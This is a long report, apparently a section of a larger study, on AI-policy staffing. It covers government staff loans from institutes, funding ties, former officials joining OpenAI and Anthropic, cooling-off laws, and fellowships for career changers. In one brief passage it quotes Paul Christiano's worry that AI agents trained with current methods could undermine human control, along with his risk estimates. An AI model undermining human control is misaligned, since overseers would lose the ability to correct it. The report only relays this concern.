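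There is no sign that this has happened. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* notes that Ball has criticised both the industry and the government, and his new boss, Jason Kwon, said he expected disagreement. But readers have to trust a person who holds both posts, and an institute's claim to independence is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Lending staff to government

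Institutes also lend people to the US government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Congress passed the law mainly to strengthen state and local government, but *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that within about five years federal agencies had begun using it to fill their own offices with outsiders.

The agency, the outside employer and the employee sign a written agreement, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, doesn't need to approve. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the employee must have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days in a career position. A loan lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, but the side that benefits more is supposed to pay the larger share. Borrowed staff can lead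 projects but can't do federal employees' annual performance reviews. The agreement should guarantee them their old job or an equivalent one, and the government tells agencies not to use loans as a way for people to change careers.

Agencies like the arrangement because ordinary federal hiring is slow and the pay is low. Borrowed staff may keep their usual salary, which can be much higher than a government one. Cui and colleagues counted 32 loans at the White House science office between January 2021 and August 2022, 18 of them from organisations other than universities. That office had 22 full-time equivalent posts of its own in the 2022 financial year, so it relied heavily on loans. The director of the national AI initiative was also on loan.

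Ben Buchanan's loan became the best-known dispute about the practice in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) relied on records the Examiner had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The records show that Matheny, then at the White House, brought in Buchanan from CSET, the institute Matheny had founded, to help write the administration's AI policies. Georgetown University, which houses CSET, kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

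Critics trace CSET's funding to an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Buchanan went on to help design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep them. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that large AI companies were using such loans of staff to shape federal policy from the inside.

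Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

Each connection the critics describe appears to be real, but together they don't show that Moskovitz or Anthropic influenced the chip policy. Anthropic wrote to the government after Buchanan had left the White House, and a company can support an existing rule without having helped write it. The Examiner itself accepted that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work, which makes the case against him weaker than the one that led Senator Chuck Grassley to open a review in 2023. That review concerned staff loans paid for by a non-profit funded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

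Buchanan can be right about the rules while his critics still have a point. The conflict-of-interest law covers matters in which a borrowed employee, a close relative or a connected organisation has a financial interest. Buchanan's connected organisation was Georgetown, but the investment belonged to one of its donors, and the rule, at least as OPM summarises it, doesn't mention donors. His critics are really objecting to that gap in the law, so his compliance doesn't answer them. His later work as an adviser to Anthropic, which The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reported, made the staffing arrangement look worse in hindsight but didn't change what he did at the time.

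Cui and colleagues defend loans on practical grounds: "Governing by assignment is vastly superior to not governing at all." They would keep the system but ask department heads to approve some senior loans and publish more about them. That seems right for a post like Buchanan's, but a part-time statistician evaluating a programme for a few months raises few of the same worries.

### Who pays, and what the money buys

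Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and RAND's emerging-technology work and is one of AVERI's donors.

Its gifts to RAND came with the unusual condition that Matheny could spend the money at his discretion. The first was $5.5 million, and his earlier work at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed the funder, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a notice from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. A second gift, of $10.5 million, followed in October 2023 on the same terms. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists later gifts of $6 million, $5 million and $2.5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) adds another $2.5 million. The six gifts total $32 million.

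The $16 million given in 2023 was less than 5% of RAND's yearly revenue when Matheny arrived. But most of RAND's income comes from grants and contracts, which usually commit an institute to work that somebody else has specified, so money that its president can spend as he likes is more useful than its size suggests. Matheny used it for a training programme in technology policy, a research fund, RAND's graduate school, its Technology and Security Policy Center and a centre for China studies.

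A funder that backs a person in this way strengthens that person's position inside the institute and gives other institutes a reason to prefer leaders the funder already trusts. RAND consulted grantmakers and donors during its search, as most non-profits would, but it didn't name them, and nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy asked for Matheny. Even without a request, a search committee can work out which candidates will bring money.

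Politicians have attacked RAND on this point. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in drafting Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He cited the $16 million and a seat Matheny held on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also wrote that the order had adopted all six recommendations a senior RAND official made to Congress.

The letter is partisan, and parts of it are weak. It calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, but Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from one couple. Its source for the trust seat is an Anthropic notice that was already a year old. Yet the gifts are on the public record, and RAND acknowledged giving the White House recommendations. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, responded to earlier criticism by saying that RAND exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank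 RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). That fairly describes what think tanks do, but it doesn't explain how RAND would handle advice that affected a company in which its donor had invested.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits from it personally, but the charity presumably does, so its ability to make grants may now depend partly on the share price of a company that some of its grantees want to regulate.

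AVERI has tried to limit the problem by spreading its funding among donors, none of whom provides a majority. Its backers include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, several individuals and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would benefit from good audits. Current and former employees of frontier developers also contribute, though executives do not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models. It is hard to check these companies without such access, and the offers are worth far less than a salary. But AVERI's independence depends on balancing interested parties, since hardly anyone who cares enough to fund AI auditing is indifferent to the results.

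### Pay

Developers also pay in shares, so advertised salaries would understate the pay gap between them and institutes. An institute's budget is a rougher but more useful guide to what it can afford.

AVERI set out to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. Average pay would be lower, because the money must also cover offices, travel, software and the research itself. RAND's revenue, which also had to cover all its costs, was about $198,000 per employee in the year before Matheny arrived. A small specialised institute can therefore pay its senior staff well by think-tank standards, while RAND can do so only for a few.

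Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $3.2 million per employee, some sixteen times what RAND took in per employee in a whole year. Revenue per employee isn't a measure of pay, and much of the money goes to computing, but a developer can still double its offer to one senior policy person with little effect on its budget. An institute would have to find a donor to do the same.

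Institutes can pay more than government agencies. In proposing a non-profit to oversee AI auditors, Brundage listed "better-than-government salaries" among its advantages. Developers can pay more than institutes, so pay alone tends to draw experienced people to the developers. Institutes have to compete on other things, such as freedom to publish, a title, or permission to keep a second job.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal when it launched, and Brundage wrote that it could hire more people with more donations. Its named team then had seven people, including him.

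## How officials and think-tank leaders moved into developers

Developers can outbid institutes and agencies for almost anyone, but their senior policy hires have come from a fairly narrow group. Many had held government office, some had overseen or advised the industry, and a few had become known for writing about it. Critics call this hiring a revolving door, a term for the movement of people between government and the industries it regulates or buys from.

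### Counting the former officials

The most detailed count comes from the Revolving Door Project, an American group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior staff of the Biden administration at AI companies on 3 August 2026. By 12 August, according to its newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), the total had passed 100, including 22 people at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. The newsletter also counts three at the data-analysis company Palantir but names only two.

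The group's researchers ran targeted searches for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They counted a company as part of the industry if its business depended heavily on AI, but not if it merely used AI products. This definition included chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, and venture capital firms that invest in AI start-ups.

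Such a search will miss people who don't make their work history public, so the real number is probably higher. The group hopes to find more names through freedom-of-information requests. But only 45 of the hundred or so people worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and some of those don't have policy jobs. Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, heads Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies, which is closer to sales than to policy.

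The tracker does not report how many officials the 98 were drawn from. Presidents make roughly 4,000 political appointments, many of them junior, and the tracker also includes senior career officials, so the 98 could be 3% of the relevant pool or 10%, depending on who counts as senior. The tracker also does not compare AI companies with other employers. Former officials have long gone to law firms, banks and defence contractors, and without figures for those it is impossible to tell whether the AI industry takes an unusual share or has simply become large enough to appear on the list.

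The group wants a future Democratic administration to refuse to rehire these people, especially for jobs in AI policy or procurement. It accepts that cuts to the civil service pushed out some officials who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have found work outside both AI and government relations. That is a fair criticism of individuals, but the list doesn't measure influence, since someone who negotiates data-centre leases counts the same as someone who meets senators.

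Republicans have also been leaving government for developers, though in smaller numbers so far. 东方财富网's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese report from 9 October, counted at least two former Trump officials whom Anthropic had appointed during the year, one to its board and one to lead its strategy on frontier computing power. It counted at least three at OpenAI, in jobs that included strategy and special projects. These figures cover senior appointments at two companies, mostly within one year, so they aren't directly comparable with the Revolving Door Project's totals. The numbers are smaller partly because most of Trump's appointees still have their jobs, while nearly all of Biden's lost theirs in January 2025.

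### When an administration ends

When a new president takes office, thousands of officials leave government at once. Companies can then recruit people who know how the Commerce Department awards money or how the Pentagon buys software, without having to persuade them to quit.

Shortly before Trump returned to office, the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* reported that OpenAI had tripled its Washington policy team to 12 people. The newcomers included Morgan Dwyer and Ben Schwartz from the office that ran the CHIPS programme of subsidies for semiconductor factories, where Dwyer had directed the building of a $39 billion investment portfolio and Schwartz had led the national-security division. Aaron Chatterji, who had coordinated the same programme from the White House, became OpenAI's chief economist. Sasha Baker came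 from the Defense Department.

OpenAI was then asking Washington for cheaper energy, faster permits for data centres and a national electricity transmission network, and it presented all three as ways to stay ahead of China. People who had just spent billions of public dollars on chip factories, partly for the same reason, were an obvious match for this work, which did not require a background in the risks of advanced AI.

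Anthropic's hires from the same period leaned towards national security. The Revolving Door Project names Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, all formerly of the National Security Council staff. Meta's nine hires all came from the State Department or the White House, including Molly Montgomery, a former deputy assistant secretary for European affairs who is now a director of public policy. Meta has billions of users abroad, so it needs people who know European governments more than most companies do.

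Officials also leave while their own side is in power. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had moved to an advisory council and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month. Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, also planned to leave. His boss, Sean Cairncross, had fallen out with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over how the administration should respond to advanced AI. Departures like these are harder for a government to handle than those after an election, because no new team is waiting to take over.

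### Hired for what he had written

Dean Ball had been stating his views publicly for years before OpenAI approached him. He ran a programme on state and local government at Stanford's Hoover Institution, then became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. According to Dille's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*, he was briefly a non-resident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Throughout the later part of his career he also wrote *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter on AI policy.

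Ball entered the White House science office in mid-April 2025. Its director, Michael Kratsios, had once sat on the foundation's board and brought Ball in, according to a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project. The profile also calls Ball the primary author of the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July. It describes him as the main architect of two executive orders, one on faster permits for data centres and the other on exporting American AI. He left on 11 August.

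Ball said he wasn't the best person to drive the plan's implementation and could do more for it from outside government, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. (The article quotes him as saying he left because of a policy disagreement, but the quotation is evidently missing a "not", since he goes on to praise his colleagues.) He rejoined the foundation as a senior fellow and has kept a non-resident post there since moving to OpenAI.

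In *That Untravell'd World*, the post announcing his next move, Ball (2026) wrote that he had been thinking for a few months about "going in" to a developer when OpenAI asked whether he was interested. He expected developers to shape or make some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and he thought his ideas would stay abstract until he had seen a developer from inside. He added that this applied to his own career and that other people could do good AI policy work from outside.

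He accepted on the condition that he would be independent. OpenAI doesn't approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and he may disagree with the company in public. He listed some exceptions. When his team launched its blog on 20 August, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) carried a notice that posts give their authors' views and not the company's. Few government affairs staff have a similar arrangement, because their job is to speak for their employer.

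The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) suggested a more commercial motive. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and 42 state attorneys general had just opened an investigation into it. A week earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. The article described hiring a main author of the government's AI plan as shrewd, but argued that it blurred the line between writing rules and profiting from them.

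The worry is reasonable, though Ball's published record counts against the simplest version of it. Before OpenAI hired him, he had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers liable for some harms, and had supported a federal law overriding state AI rules. OpenAI held both positions too. He wrote that he took the job because he and OpenAI's leaders shared many objectives. The company seems to have hired someone who already agreed with it on much and could argue well. It is unclear whether he would have got the offer without his four months in the White House.

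### A seat before a job

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Paul Christiano both served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that helps choose the company's directors. One later joined Anthropic's management, and the other joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the parent of Anthropic's main rival.

Cuéllar left the California Supreme Court in 2021 to become president of the Carnegie Endowment, where he co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation. In 2025 he co-led a study that informed California's SB 53. The law requires high-revenue developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

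Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026, while still at Carnegie. He had already announced that he would leave in July and return to Stanford to lead its Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. On 4 August Anthropic named him chief global affairs officer instead.

A company spokesperson told Dastin that Anthropic had chosen a consensus builder who knew both government and AI. Cuéllar's job includes finding common ground with an administration that had blacklisted the company and restricted its exports that year. Oren Cass, a friend of his who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, expected him to be "open-minded" about the administration's positions.

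Cuéllar helped shape SB 53, a law on AI developers, and within about a year Anthropic had given him a seat and then a job. This could look like a reward for helping to pass the law, but that would be odd, because SB 53 imposes duties and fines on Anthropic as well as its competitors.

The Trust seat is a more serious matter. Anthropic says that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company, so it had some say in Cuéllar's appointment as an overseer. About seven months later, it hired him. The seat let both sides find out whether they could work together, which is sensible recruitment. But future trustees will know the company may offer them a job, and those who want one have a reason not to annoy its leaders. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar held back. A rule that trustees can't join the company for a year or two after leaving would remove the doubt, though it would mean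 losing a few good candidates.

Other trustees have left for different reasons. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's explanation that Jason Matheny resigned in December 2023 to head off conflicts with RAND's policy work, and that Christiano resigned in April 2024 to take a government post. The Trust has only four seats, and in under three years its trustees included a think-tank president, a future government official and a future executive of the company. There are evidently few people whom everyone in the field trusts with such a seat.

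Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, where he started a project to test frontier models independently that became METR.

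On 16 April 2024, the Commerce Secretary named Christiano head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute*, 2024). He would design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In June 2025 the Trump administration re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST, its parent agency. Christiano stayed on through the change of administration as a senior technical adviser.

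On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. The foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards. The foundation also says he remains a CAISI adviser and will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported instead that he was leaving CAISI while still advising a government safety office.

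Christiano works in government while serving on OpenAI's foundation board. His recusals deal with the obvious conflict of interest, but they also remove him from the testing that CAISI first hired him to do.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of advanced AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said the figures reflected his beliefs, not a precise model. He worried that automated AI research could soon speed up progress sharply, and that current methods of training AI agents could lead them to undermine human control. He joined the board because he believed the company could reduce the danger significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion."

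He also wrote that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. The warning is useful because a respected name on a board can reassure people who haven't checked anything. Financial News reported both a hope that he would strengthen safety efforts and a suspicion that OpenAI wanted influence over regulation. Christiano fits this report's definition of safety-minded, and his new role is to oversee the company, so the suspicion seems weaker than it would be for someone hired to lobby. The test of that oversight is whether the committee stops or delays something over management's objections.

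### Party ties

Hiring staff from one administration may hurt a developer's relations with the next when the party in power changes. By mid-2025 Anthropic had hired several former Biden staff, which annoyed Trump administration officials working on AI. According to The Information, the company spent months trying to fill its top government relations job and in June was close to hiring a Republican.

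After more internal discussion, Anthropic called off the hire and instead promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in Obama's White House. The article doesn't give the year, but it mentions Anthropic's opposition to a proposed ban on state AI rules, which Congress debated in the summer of 2025, so the date is almost certainly June 2025. Jack Clark said afterwards that the company was bringing in another person to be its main contact in Washington, reporting to Heck. He wouldn't say whether that person was a Republican.

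The company's reasons for changing its mind aren't public. It may have preferred a colleague who knew its positions, or the candidate may not have agreed with them. Relations with the administration then got worse. In October Sacks accused Clark of "fearmongering" over an essay about the dangers of unpredictable AI, and early in 2026 the dispute with the Pentagon began. The candidate's party membership wouldn't have settled the Pentagon dispute, which was about what the military could do with Claude.

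Anthropic has since gained Republican ties in other ways. On 13 February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, deputy White House chief of staff for policy coordination in Trump's first term, to its board. Liddell had also held senior posts at Microsoft and General Motors. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026), Daniela Amodei praised his record in technology, public service and governance. He had been out of the White House for five years, so Anthropic gained more from his standing among Republicans than from any current knowledge of who does what there.

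Anthropic has also paid for help without hiring. In the first half of 2026 it paid $1.54 million to outside lobbying firms, including Ballard Partners, which has close links to Trump. The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reported in the spring that Harrison Fields, Trump's deputy press secretary until August 2025, had consulted for the company. Fields said he wasn't on the staff and didn't lobby for it. In the same article, the reporters wrote that he started in 2025, but Anthropic said the relationship went back to 2024, before his latest White House job. More importantly, the article doesn't explain whether the work stopped while he was in office.

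Consultants of this kind do not appear in lobbying filings or staff lists. The Revolving Door Project looks for employees and directors, so it would probably miss a Democrat in the same position.

OpenAI hired staff with ties to both parties from the start. Its enlarged Washington team included Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, two former aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, alongside the former Biden officials. Its regional hires of September 2026 also had ties to both parties. Jessica Schumer, who covers the mostly Democratic Northeast, was once chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, according to Curi, while a Republican covers the Southeast.

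Party doesn't decide every appointment. In August, after a year of trouble with a Republican administration, Anthropic gave its most senior policy job to Cuéllar, a Democrat. His friendships with conservatives such as Cass, with whom he had organized bipartisan lunches, may have mattered more than his party.

### Former ministers

George Osborne was Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister) from 2010 to 2016. He later edited a London newspaper and worked in investment banking. On 16 December 2025 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced that Osborne would head OpenAI for Countries, which works with governments on building data centres and other AI infrastructure. He is based in London.

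Lightcap said governments needed help understanding how AI fitted into their economic strategies and into services such as health and education, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). That job suits someone who can talk to a finance minister as an equal, and Osborne did not need a record in AI policy to get it. He had spent six years in government deciding which large projects it would pay for.

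Anthropic has also recruited in Britain. Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, advises the company. Unlike Osborne, he brought direct experience of AI policy, because his government had set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. Financial News reported that Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, stepped down on 7 September 2026 as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research, and joined Anthropic.

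### Cooling-off rules

A cooling-off rule limits how soon former officials can contact or lobby their old offices. The main American one is section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law. It doesn't stop anyone from taking a job. It restricts what they can say to the government on an employer's behalf once they have it, and it has several layers:

- A former executive-branch employee may never try to influence the government, for someone else, on a specific matter such as a contract, licence or investigation that they personally worked on in a substantial way.
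- For specific matters that were merely under their responsibility in their last year, the ban lasts two years.
- Senior officials, whom the law mostly identifies by pay, may not contact their old department or agency for one year to seek official action on anything.
- For the most senior, such as cabinet members and the highest-paid White House staff, the ban lasts two years and covers top officials across the executive branch.

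The permanent ban applies only to matters that involve particular parties, so it doesn't cover a general policy such as the AI Action Plan or a rule for the whole industry. The law also allows almost all work behind the scenes. A former official can tell colleagues whom to call, which argument will persuade that person and how to phrase the letter, as long as somebody else signs it. The agency bans don't stop a former executive-branch official from lobbying Congress, where developers do much of their lobbying.

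The one-year lobbying ban starts when a senior official leaves government, wherever they go next. Ball left the White House on 11 August 2025 and started at OpenAI on 6 July 2026, after working at the Foundation for American Innovation in between. Whether his pay made him a senior official isn't public. If it did, he would have been barred from lobbying the White House for about his first five weeks at OpenAI, and the rest of the ban would have passed while he was at the foundation. There is no sign that he went there for that reason, but an institute is a convenient place to wait out a ban because former officials can publish, keep up contacts and earn a salary there.

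| Person | Last main public post | Left it | Joined a developer or its board | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | White House science office | August 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | 11 months |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | January 2021 | Anthropic's board, February 2026 | 5 years |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California Supreme Court | 2021 | Anthropic, August 2026 | nearly 5 years |
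| George Osborne | UK Chancellor | July 2016 | OpenAI, December 2025 | 9 years |
| Paul Christiano | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | still an adviser | OpenAI Foundation board, September 2026 | none |

Of these five, section 207 could have made a practical difference only to Ball. Cuéllar's last office was in a state court, which the law doesn't cover. Christiano hasn't left, so section 208 applies to him instead. This conflict-of-interest rule also applies to staff on loan from institutes, and it covers organisations that an official serves as a director. He has recused himself from all model evaluations, not only those involving OpenAI, presumably because a test of a rival's model could affect OpenAI too.

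By January 2026, the one-year ban on approaching their old agencies had expired for almost everyone on the Revolving Door Project's list. Only a few of the most senior Biden officials had to wait until January 2027. The former officials' political opponents now run those agencies, so their contacts will be most useful if a Democrat wins in 2028, which supports the group's view that companies are hedging. Many of them also know how a procurement office or an export-licensing system works, which is useful whoever is president.

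Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, former ministers must ask for advice before they take any job in the two years after leaving office, and the advice normally includes a ban on lobbying the government for those two years. The rules are broader than the American law in that they cover the job itself and can set conditions on it, but they are much weaker because they have no legal force. In 2017 Osborne accepted the editorship of the *Evening Standard* before the advisory committee had finished reviewing the appointment, and the committee could only criticise him. The government abolished the committee in October 2025 and passed former ministers' cases to its independent adviser on ministerial standards.

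Osborne's two years under the ministerial rules ended in 2018, long before OpenAI hired him. Sunak's lasted until July 2026, so he couldn't lobby British ministers for Anthropic when he began advising it in 2025. The rules didn't apply to Clifford, who had not been a minister.

Both countries' rules also leave former officials free to lobby foreign governments for a private company. OpenAI wants Osborne to deal with governments around the world, and the British rules would have let him lobby a minister in Paris or Abu Dhabi the day after he left the Treasury. The American law restricts former officials who work for foreign governments, but that restriction doesn't apply to a former American diplomat who meets European regulators for a San Francisco company.

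## How experienced people from other fields get in

OpenAI approached Dean Ball, and Anthropic hired Cuéllar when he was already on its Trust. A lawyer, official or manager with fifteen years' experience but no reputation in AI usually has to apply. They typically learn the subject, take a course or fellowship, meet people who can recommend them, pass a work test and start a first post. People drop out at every step, and nobody has good figures on how many.

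The most detailed accounts from the applicants' side come from two rounds of interviews published in 2026 by a small team whose members were themselves trying to move into AI safety, at their own expense. The team first asked employers how they hire for what the field calls generalist roles, which cover operations, organisation-building and research management. It wrote to about 20 organisations, heard back from 12 and reported on eight interviews. These were seven conversations, two of them with the same person, and one written reply, so they drew on at most seven people. The team asked which hiring channels worked, how employers judged a candidate's fit, which roles and skills were hardest to find, and whether the whole field was short of such people.

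The team then did 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to make the move and seven with organisation leaders or people who match candidates to jobs. Thirteen people, who averaged 15 years' experience, called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

Samples like these can show that something happens and how people explain it, but not how often it happens. Most of the 18 applicants came forward after the team's first article, which described an unreliable route into the field, so people with a grievance were more likely to volunteer than people who had found a job easily. The team didn't separate applicants who had succeeded from those still looking. It had originally wanted to set up a fellowship for generalists, and it acknowledged that this might have affected what it heard. The interviews were mostly about operations and management jobs at non-profits,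 so they are a better guide to hiring at a policy institute than at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Learning the subject

Suppose a lawyer who has spent fifteen years on bank regulation wants to work on AI policy. She needs to know roughly how developers train and test their models, which laws already apply, and what people in the field disagree about. No employer is assessing her yet, so she can take a weekend or a year to learn this.

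Short events can help an experienced lawyer decide whether to move into AI policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, ran the three-day *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation. The previous year's workshop had 42 participants. Horizon pays for travel and accommodation, and participants meet officials, congressional staff and think-tank researchers. These introductions may be more useful to her than the panels.

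Horizon also runs a longer Career Accelerator, which offers nine months of remote support, including a mentor with policy experience and advice from Horizon's staff (*Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026). Some participants also get money to help them change careers. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Program Director*, the accelerator had 45 people in its second cohort and had approved 15 career grants.

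GovAI's US AI Policy Program suits the lawyer better still. It lasts eight weeks and is part-time, so she wouldn't have to resign to do it. It takes graduate students and professionals from fields such as national security, law, economics and public policy. Participants do guided independent study and attend workshops and seminars with experts.

Most of the professionals the team interviewed had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications, conferences and mentoring. At ten hours a week alongside a full-time job, 300 hours takes about seven months. This unpaid preparation favours people with savings or a partner's salary. Three interviewees said they could afford it but knew others who couldn't.

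### Fellowships

GovAI's main programme is a three-month fellowship, which it runs twice a year in London and Washington for 60 to 70 people at a time. It accepts about 0.5% of applicants. If that rate holds for each round, 12,000 to 14,000 people apply each time.

The rate is so low partly because applying has become easy. Employers told the interview team that AI-written applications had made volume a poor sign of real interest. A well-prepared lawyer's chances are therefore presumably better than one in 200, though still not good.

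Selectors for GovAI's three-month fellowship in Washington look for relevant expertise, which can take many forms, and judgement about which research or policy directions are worth pursuing. They set no strict degree requirement. Fellows must attend in person and receive $21,000 in total, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. That might suit a recent graduate, but a lawyer with a mortgage would have to take leave or resign, with no promise of a job afterwards.

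In September 2026, GovAI was recruiting a manager to pilot programmes for people its current formats don't suit, including senior professionals. It gave a senior visitor scheme as one example of what the manager might try in the first year, but had not published a size, length or pay for it.

Other institutes already take senior people. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has a separate senior level, and its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes Kevin Cutright, a retired lieutenant colonel in the US Army. The Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, runs an accelerator on AI and nuclear policy for mid-career security professionals. It picked its first cohort from over 100 applicants in the armed forces, government agencies, national laboratories and elsewhere, according to its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort*.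 Members presumably return to the same jobs knowing more about AI, which adds to the field's capacity without anyone having to change employer.

There are fewer programmes for generalists than for researchers. By one count from early 2026, more than 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while about seven programmes for everyone else would train around 300. The organisers of the Generator Residency, a new three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists, made the count and had an interest in showing a gap. They were thinking mainly of ambitious junior people, so even the new places were not meant for someone with fifteen years' experience.

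### Placements in government

The Horizon Fellowship is the largest of these schemes for American government work. It places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and similar fields in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, another job notice, says Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing 35 more in 2026.

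Until recently the fellowship had no level for someone like the lawyer. Horizon added a senior level for the 2027 cohort, for people who typically have 12 or more years of full-time work, including extensive leadership experience. Senior fellows will usually lead a stream of work or advise senior decision-makers.

In July 2026, Horizon opened a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people to executive-branch offices to work on AI security as soon as possible. Candidates must be US citizens and useful from the first day, and Horizon prefers those with a security clearance, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). These criteria favor a former official much more than a lawyer who has never worked in government.

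| Scheme | Typical experience | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI fellowship, Washington | No strict requirement | $21,000 for three months |
| Horizon fellow | 3 or more years, or a PhD | $130,000 a year |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12 or more years | $190,000 a year or more |
| Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 6 years or more | $170,000 to $200,000 a year or more |
| Rapid Response senior fellow | 10 to 15 years or more | from $250,000 a year |

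Horizon pays its fellows, so a host office gets a senior person without using its own salary budget. But the regular fellowship takes about a year from application to starting work, which is hard on anyone who has lost a job. Applications for 2027 closed at the end of August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows then train part-time and remotely from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and normally start work in the summer.

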